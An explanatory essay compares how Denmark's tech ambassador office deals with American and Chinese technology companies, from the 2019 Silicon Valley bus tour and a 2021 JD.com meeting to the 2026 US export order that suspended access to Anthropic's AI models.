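Officially, the office's dealings with Chinese and American companies don't differ. Martin Rune Hoxer, who ran the Danish innovation centre in Shanghai, told FST Government in 2021 that the mandate in China was "no different" from the one in the United States or Europe. The aim everywhere was to start talks with big technology companies and governments.

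In practice the office has concentrated on American companies. Its diplomats have met Google, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft and pressed the industry on disinformation, privacy and cyber threats. The only easy-to-find meeting with a named Chinese company was with the online retailer JD.com in 2021, and much of it was about trade. There may well have been others, since the office publishes little about its meetings in either country.

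Hoxer was also describing his colleagues' mandate. "I'm not a policy shaper", he said in the same interview, explaining that his own job was to bring Danish and Chinese researchers together.

The office never divided its staff equally either. *Denmark's first ever ambassador to Silicon Valley tackles promise and pitfalls*, in The Washington Diplomat, put the staff under Casper Klynge at roughly a dozen people in Silicon Valley, four in Copenhagen and three in Beijing, with a presence in Nairobi to follow. Klynge told Rubin and Bojesen (2019), in *Dansk diplomati efter den teknologiske revolution*, that he worked in Silicon Valley because many of the companies that matter most to Danes' daily lives are on the American West Coast. That is a good reason to give American companies more attention, but it means the same mandate led to quite different work in the two countries.

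### Getting a meeting in Silicon Valley

American companies did not have to meet the ambassador, and some avoided it. Klynge told Rubin and Bojesen that he once waited nine months to meet a director at one of the largest companies in Silicon Valley, although he had several specific matters to raise that were high priorities for the Danish government. Other companies were open and cooperative from the first day. He did not name the company that kept him waiting, but he said the arrogance in some executive offices had shaken him and was a problem for democracy.

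The ambassador's unclear role was part of the difficulty. In an interview with the Internet Health Report, Klynge called his office "an embassy startup" and said the two sides had no common understanding of what an embassy to companies should do.

Diplomats also have to find the right person at a company. Ittelson and Rauchbauer found in 2023 that company structures were hard to understand and could change without notice. An adviser who meets the head of child safety at a social media company may have to start again after a reorganisation.

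The companies, in turn, complained to Ittelson and Rauchbauer that diplomats often did not understand how policy affects technology development, and that some had little say in their own capitals. Some companies saw governments mainly as customers and were reluctant to discuss wider policy with them. Danish tech diplomats may have more say at home than most, because the office also has staff inside the Foreign Ministry in Copenhagen.

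Staff in Palo Alto described their work in 2024 to Kristin Eggeling, who wrote about her visit for the USC Center on Public Diplomacy. They approached local politicians, made contact with companies, and met other countries' diplomats to agree on common positions. They saw Mark Zuckerberg's first appearance before Congress, in 2018, as a turning point because it made the industry realise that its reputation was at risk. If they are right, pressure from American politicians did a good deal to help Danish diplomats gain access to the companies.

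### The bus tour of April 2019

The best-documented case is a tour that Klynge organised with his Australian counterpart in April 2019. They gathered diplomats from more than 20 countries in San Francisco to discuss cyber threats and cooperation between governments, then took them by bus through Silicon Valley to meetings with companies including Microsoft, Facebook, Apple, Google and the security software company Symantec.

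Klynge gave Rubin and Bojesen two reasons for the tour. The ambassadors would hear how the industry saw new technology and its threats, and the companies would hear a group of like-minded countries tell them to take more responsibility. A company has more reason to meet twenty countries together than one small country, which it can easily keep waiting. In *Diplomacy in the Digital Age*, Klynge, Ekman and Waedegaard (2020) also argued for new coalitions of governments, industry and international institutions. Klynge and Waedegaard were drawing on their own experience of leading the office.

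The tour's results are less clear. Klynge said that tech diplomacy had given Denmark an unusual ability to bring countries together, which is a gain in standing among governments. He did not mention any promise from a company. The annual Cyber and Tech Retreat is private, so outsiders can't check whether later meetings produced more.

### What Denmark asks of American companies

The subjects are mostly problems that the companies' products cause or make worse. Ittelson and Rauchbauer list cybersecurity, disinformation, terrorist content, privacy, digital taxation, responsible AI and data ethics. Klynge said in 2019 that his team was also talking to several companies about deepfakes (realistic but fake video or audio made with AI) and was worried about their use before elections.

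Klynge said it was often necessary to bang on the table with the companies, which complained in return. He said people often scolded him about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018. About a year and a half later, he found companies and investors more understanding of the law, which he attributed partly to new scandals over personal data.

It is hard to show that any of this changed a company's behaviour. *TechPlomacy in the news*, the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' list of press coverage, includes a Politiken headline from August 2021 in which technology giants say they listen when Denmark speaks. But companies have good reason to be polite to a government that helps to write EU law.

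Even less public evidence exists about the office's dealings with the companies that build the most advanced AI. Ittelson and Rauchbauer named OpenAI in 2023 among the influential companies in the Bay Area, and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark lists AI governance among the office's daily subjects in 2026. But the ministry names no AI developer there, and it is unclear whether the office met OpenAI or Anthropic in 2025 or 2026. The Danish Film Institute's *Techplomacy* (2026), Susanne Kovács's documentary about Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard's time as ambassador, may show more of how such meetings go than the ministry's pages do.

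### What Klynge saw in China

Klynge sounded impressed by China in his 2018 comments. He told ScandAsia that the Chinese government's resources and its willingness to develop AI together with the big companies were "very significant". After four days in the country, he wrote that technology was at the top of the Communist Party's development plans and wondered whether he had seen "a glimpse of the new world order". He also wrote that the weak division between public and private complicated things for foreign technology companies.

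He looked forward to talks with the industry and the Chinese authorities, but did not name a company or a ministry. It is unclear how many of these planned talks the office held.

By 2019 he was more guarded. He told Rubin and Bojesen that many people now spoke of a technology race between the United States and China, with Europe a little on the sidelines. He saw it partly as a contest over whether technology would serve democracy and rights or more control and surveillance, and he wanted Europe to keep a strong bond with the United States. But he said the United States, like China and many other places, had given privacy too little weight. Still, Denmark was now talking to American companies as a critical ally, and it had no such alliance with China.

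### The meeting with JD.com

On 9 April 2021 the Danish ambassador to China, Thomas Østrup Møller, visited JD.com's headquarters in Beijing, and Meldgaard joined the discussion online from Copenhagen. This account comes from JD.com's own blog (Liu, 2021, *Ambassador of Denmark to China Visits JD.com*).

JD.com presented its plans for a Danish "national pavilion" (an online section for Danish brands on its platform for imported goods) and a programme to make its supply chain greener. Møller wanted the pavilion to bring in more small and medium-sized Danish companies, and he hoped for cooperation on health, logistics and technology. The company pointed out that Lego's shop on its site had more than 13 million followers.

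Meldgaard said she hoped to continue the dialogue by "learning more about" JD.com's efforts to protect data and its views on the industry's responsibilities. The office also raises these subjects in California, which gives some support to Hoxer's claim of a common mandate. But her wording was much gentler than Klynge's descriptions of his talks with American companies. A company blog would probably leave out anything sharper, and complaints are rarely appropriate at a first meeting.

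The office also gained access in a different way. The Danish ambassador to China led the visit, and JD.com had an obvious reason to receive him because it already earned money from Danish goods. This trade probably helped secure the meeting, but it probably also made criticism harder to voice.

### Other Danish contacts with China

Many Danes outside the Tech Ambassador's office also meet Chinese technology companies and officials, and their work can be mistaken for the office's. A group that visited Alibaba in Hangzhou in 2025 was made up of members of the Danish Chamber of Commerce in China, according to the chamber's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). After the 2018 blockchain study trip, one contributor to Innovation Centre Denmark's report only suggested adding companies such as Alibaba and Baidu to future visits.

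In March 2025, Jeppe Kofod led a Danish business delegation to a forum on technology and industry in Haidian, a district of Beijing with many technology companies. The district's Communist Party secretary, Zhang Ge, spoke there, according to the Beijing Foreign Affairs Office's *Danish Business Delegation Visits Haidian District* (2025). Kofod was no longer foreign minister, so he did not speak for the Danish government.

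It is unclear whether the Tech Ambassador or the office's staff ever met Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei or ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, or which Chinese ministries they dealt with. Distance would have made it harder to meet Alibaba, which has its headquarters in Hangzhou, and Tencent and Huawei, which have theirs in Shenzhen. Both cities are more than 1,000 kilometres from the embassy in Beijing, while Google and Meta are a short drive from Palo Alto. Denmark also has less need to go to Beijing about TikTok, because the app's European business is run from Dublin and falls under EU law.

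Huawei is the most obvious gap. In 2019, Rubin and Bojesen mentioned the debate about Huawei and 5G mobile networks to Klynge and asked whether American companies also posed problems. He answered with Facebook and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. In 2021 the Danish parliament passed a law that lets the authorities block deals between telecom operators and suppliers on security grounds. The law gives Huawei a reason to talk to Denmark, mainly to the security authorities that apply it. It is unclear whether the law affected the Tech Ambassador's contacts in China.

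### Climate research and surveillance

Hoxer described China mostly as a partner. He wanted to work with it on climate change and the green transition, where Denmark has strong companies. He was about to visit several Chinese districts to promote Danish and Nordic clean technology, including digital tools for measuring water use. His centre had also written a report on AI in Chinese health care. Innovation centres normally do this kind of work, and it doesn't show what the Tech Ambassador's staff in Beijing were doing.

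His interviewer then asked about social credit scoring, facial recognition and AI surveillance in China. Hoxer replied that every country has to decide for itself, and that Denmark follows its own values of social responsibility, democracy and safety. He also gave examples of privacy scandals from South Korea (leaked surveillance footage) and the United States (Cambridge Analytica), but none from China.

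A Danish official living in Shanghai has good reason to be careful about public criticism. Klynge could call American executives arrogant in a Danish journal and probably risk nothing worse than another long wait for a meeting. But public criticism of Chinese surveillance is criticism of the Chinese government, which can create problems for Danish exporters and researchers. The Danish approach was also becoming more defensive. By 2024 the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs was warning in its strategy that microchip supply chains were less robust than it had assumed.

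### Are American companies really more independent?

The usual explanation for these differences, that American technology companies are private and Chinese ones follow the state, is only partly right. Hoxer noted in 2021 that the Chinese government had stopped some technology giants from expanding into areas such as finance, so the companies' plans did not always match the government's wishes. In June 2026 the US government also showed how much control it has over an American AI company.

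Anthropic received an export control order on 12 June, three days after it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order required it to cut off access for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

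The Danish Computerworld article *Det kommer USA's pludselige forbud mod udlændinges brug af AI-model* (2026) correctly reported that Washington had ordered Anthropic to close Fable 5 to all non-Americans. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and a second model for every customer, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic began to restore access the next day. Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported that the government had let the company bring back Mythos 5 in a limited way a few days before 30 June.

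Jan Damsgaard, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, told Computerworld that the order had destroyed an illusion. He said that AI was a piece in a geopolitical game and that Denmark did not own it. For those 18 days, a Danish company that relied on Fable 5 was in much the same position as one that relies on a Chinese supplier, because a foreign government could cut off its access without warning.

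Anthropic, however, published the terms of the order on the day it arrived, said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and argued that the weakness the government seemed to have in mind was minor. A Chinese company would be very unlikely to dispute an order from Beijing so openly. Danish diplomats can therefore learn from an American company where it disagrees with its own government, sometimes just by reading its website.

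Governments handled the talks about getting access back. The EU and the United States were discussing a special arrangement by 17 June, according to Computerworld's *Efter forbud mod Mythos 5 og Fable 5* (2026). G7 leaders discussed access for "trusted partners" at their summit in Évian-les-Bains, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026). Denmark is not a G7 member, but the EU takes part in G7 meetings, so Denmark had at least an indirect voice.

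It is unclear whether the Tech Ambassador's office responded to the order. Its staff in Palo Alto could have asked Anthropic what the order covered and when Danish customers might get the models back. But Anthropic had no power to lift the order, so any Danish objection had to go to Washington through the embassy or the EU.
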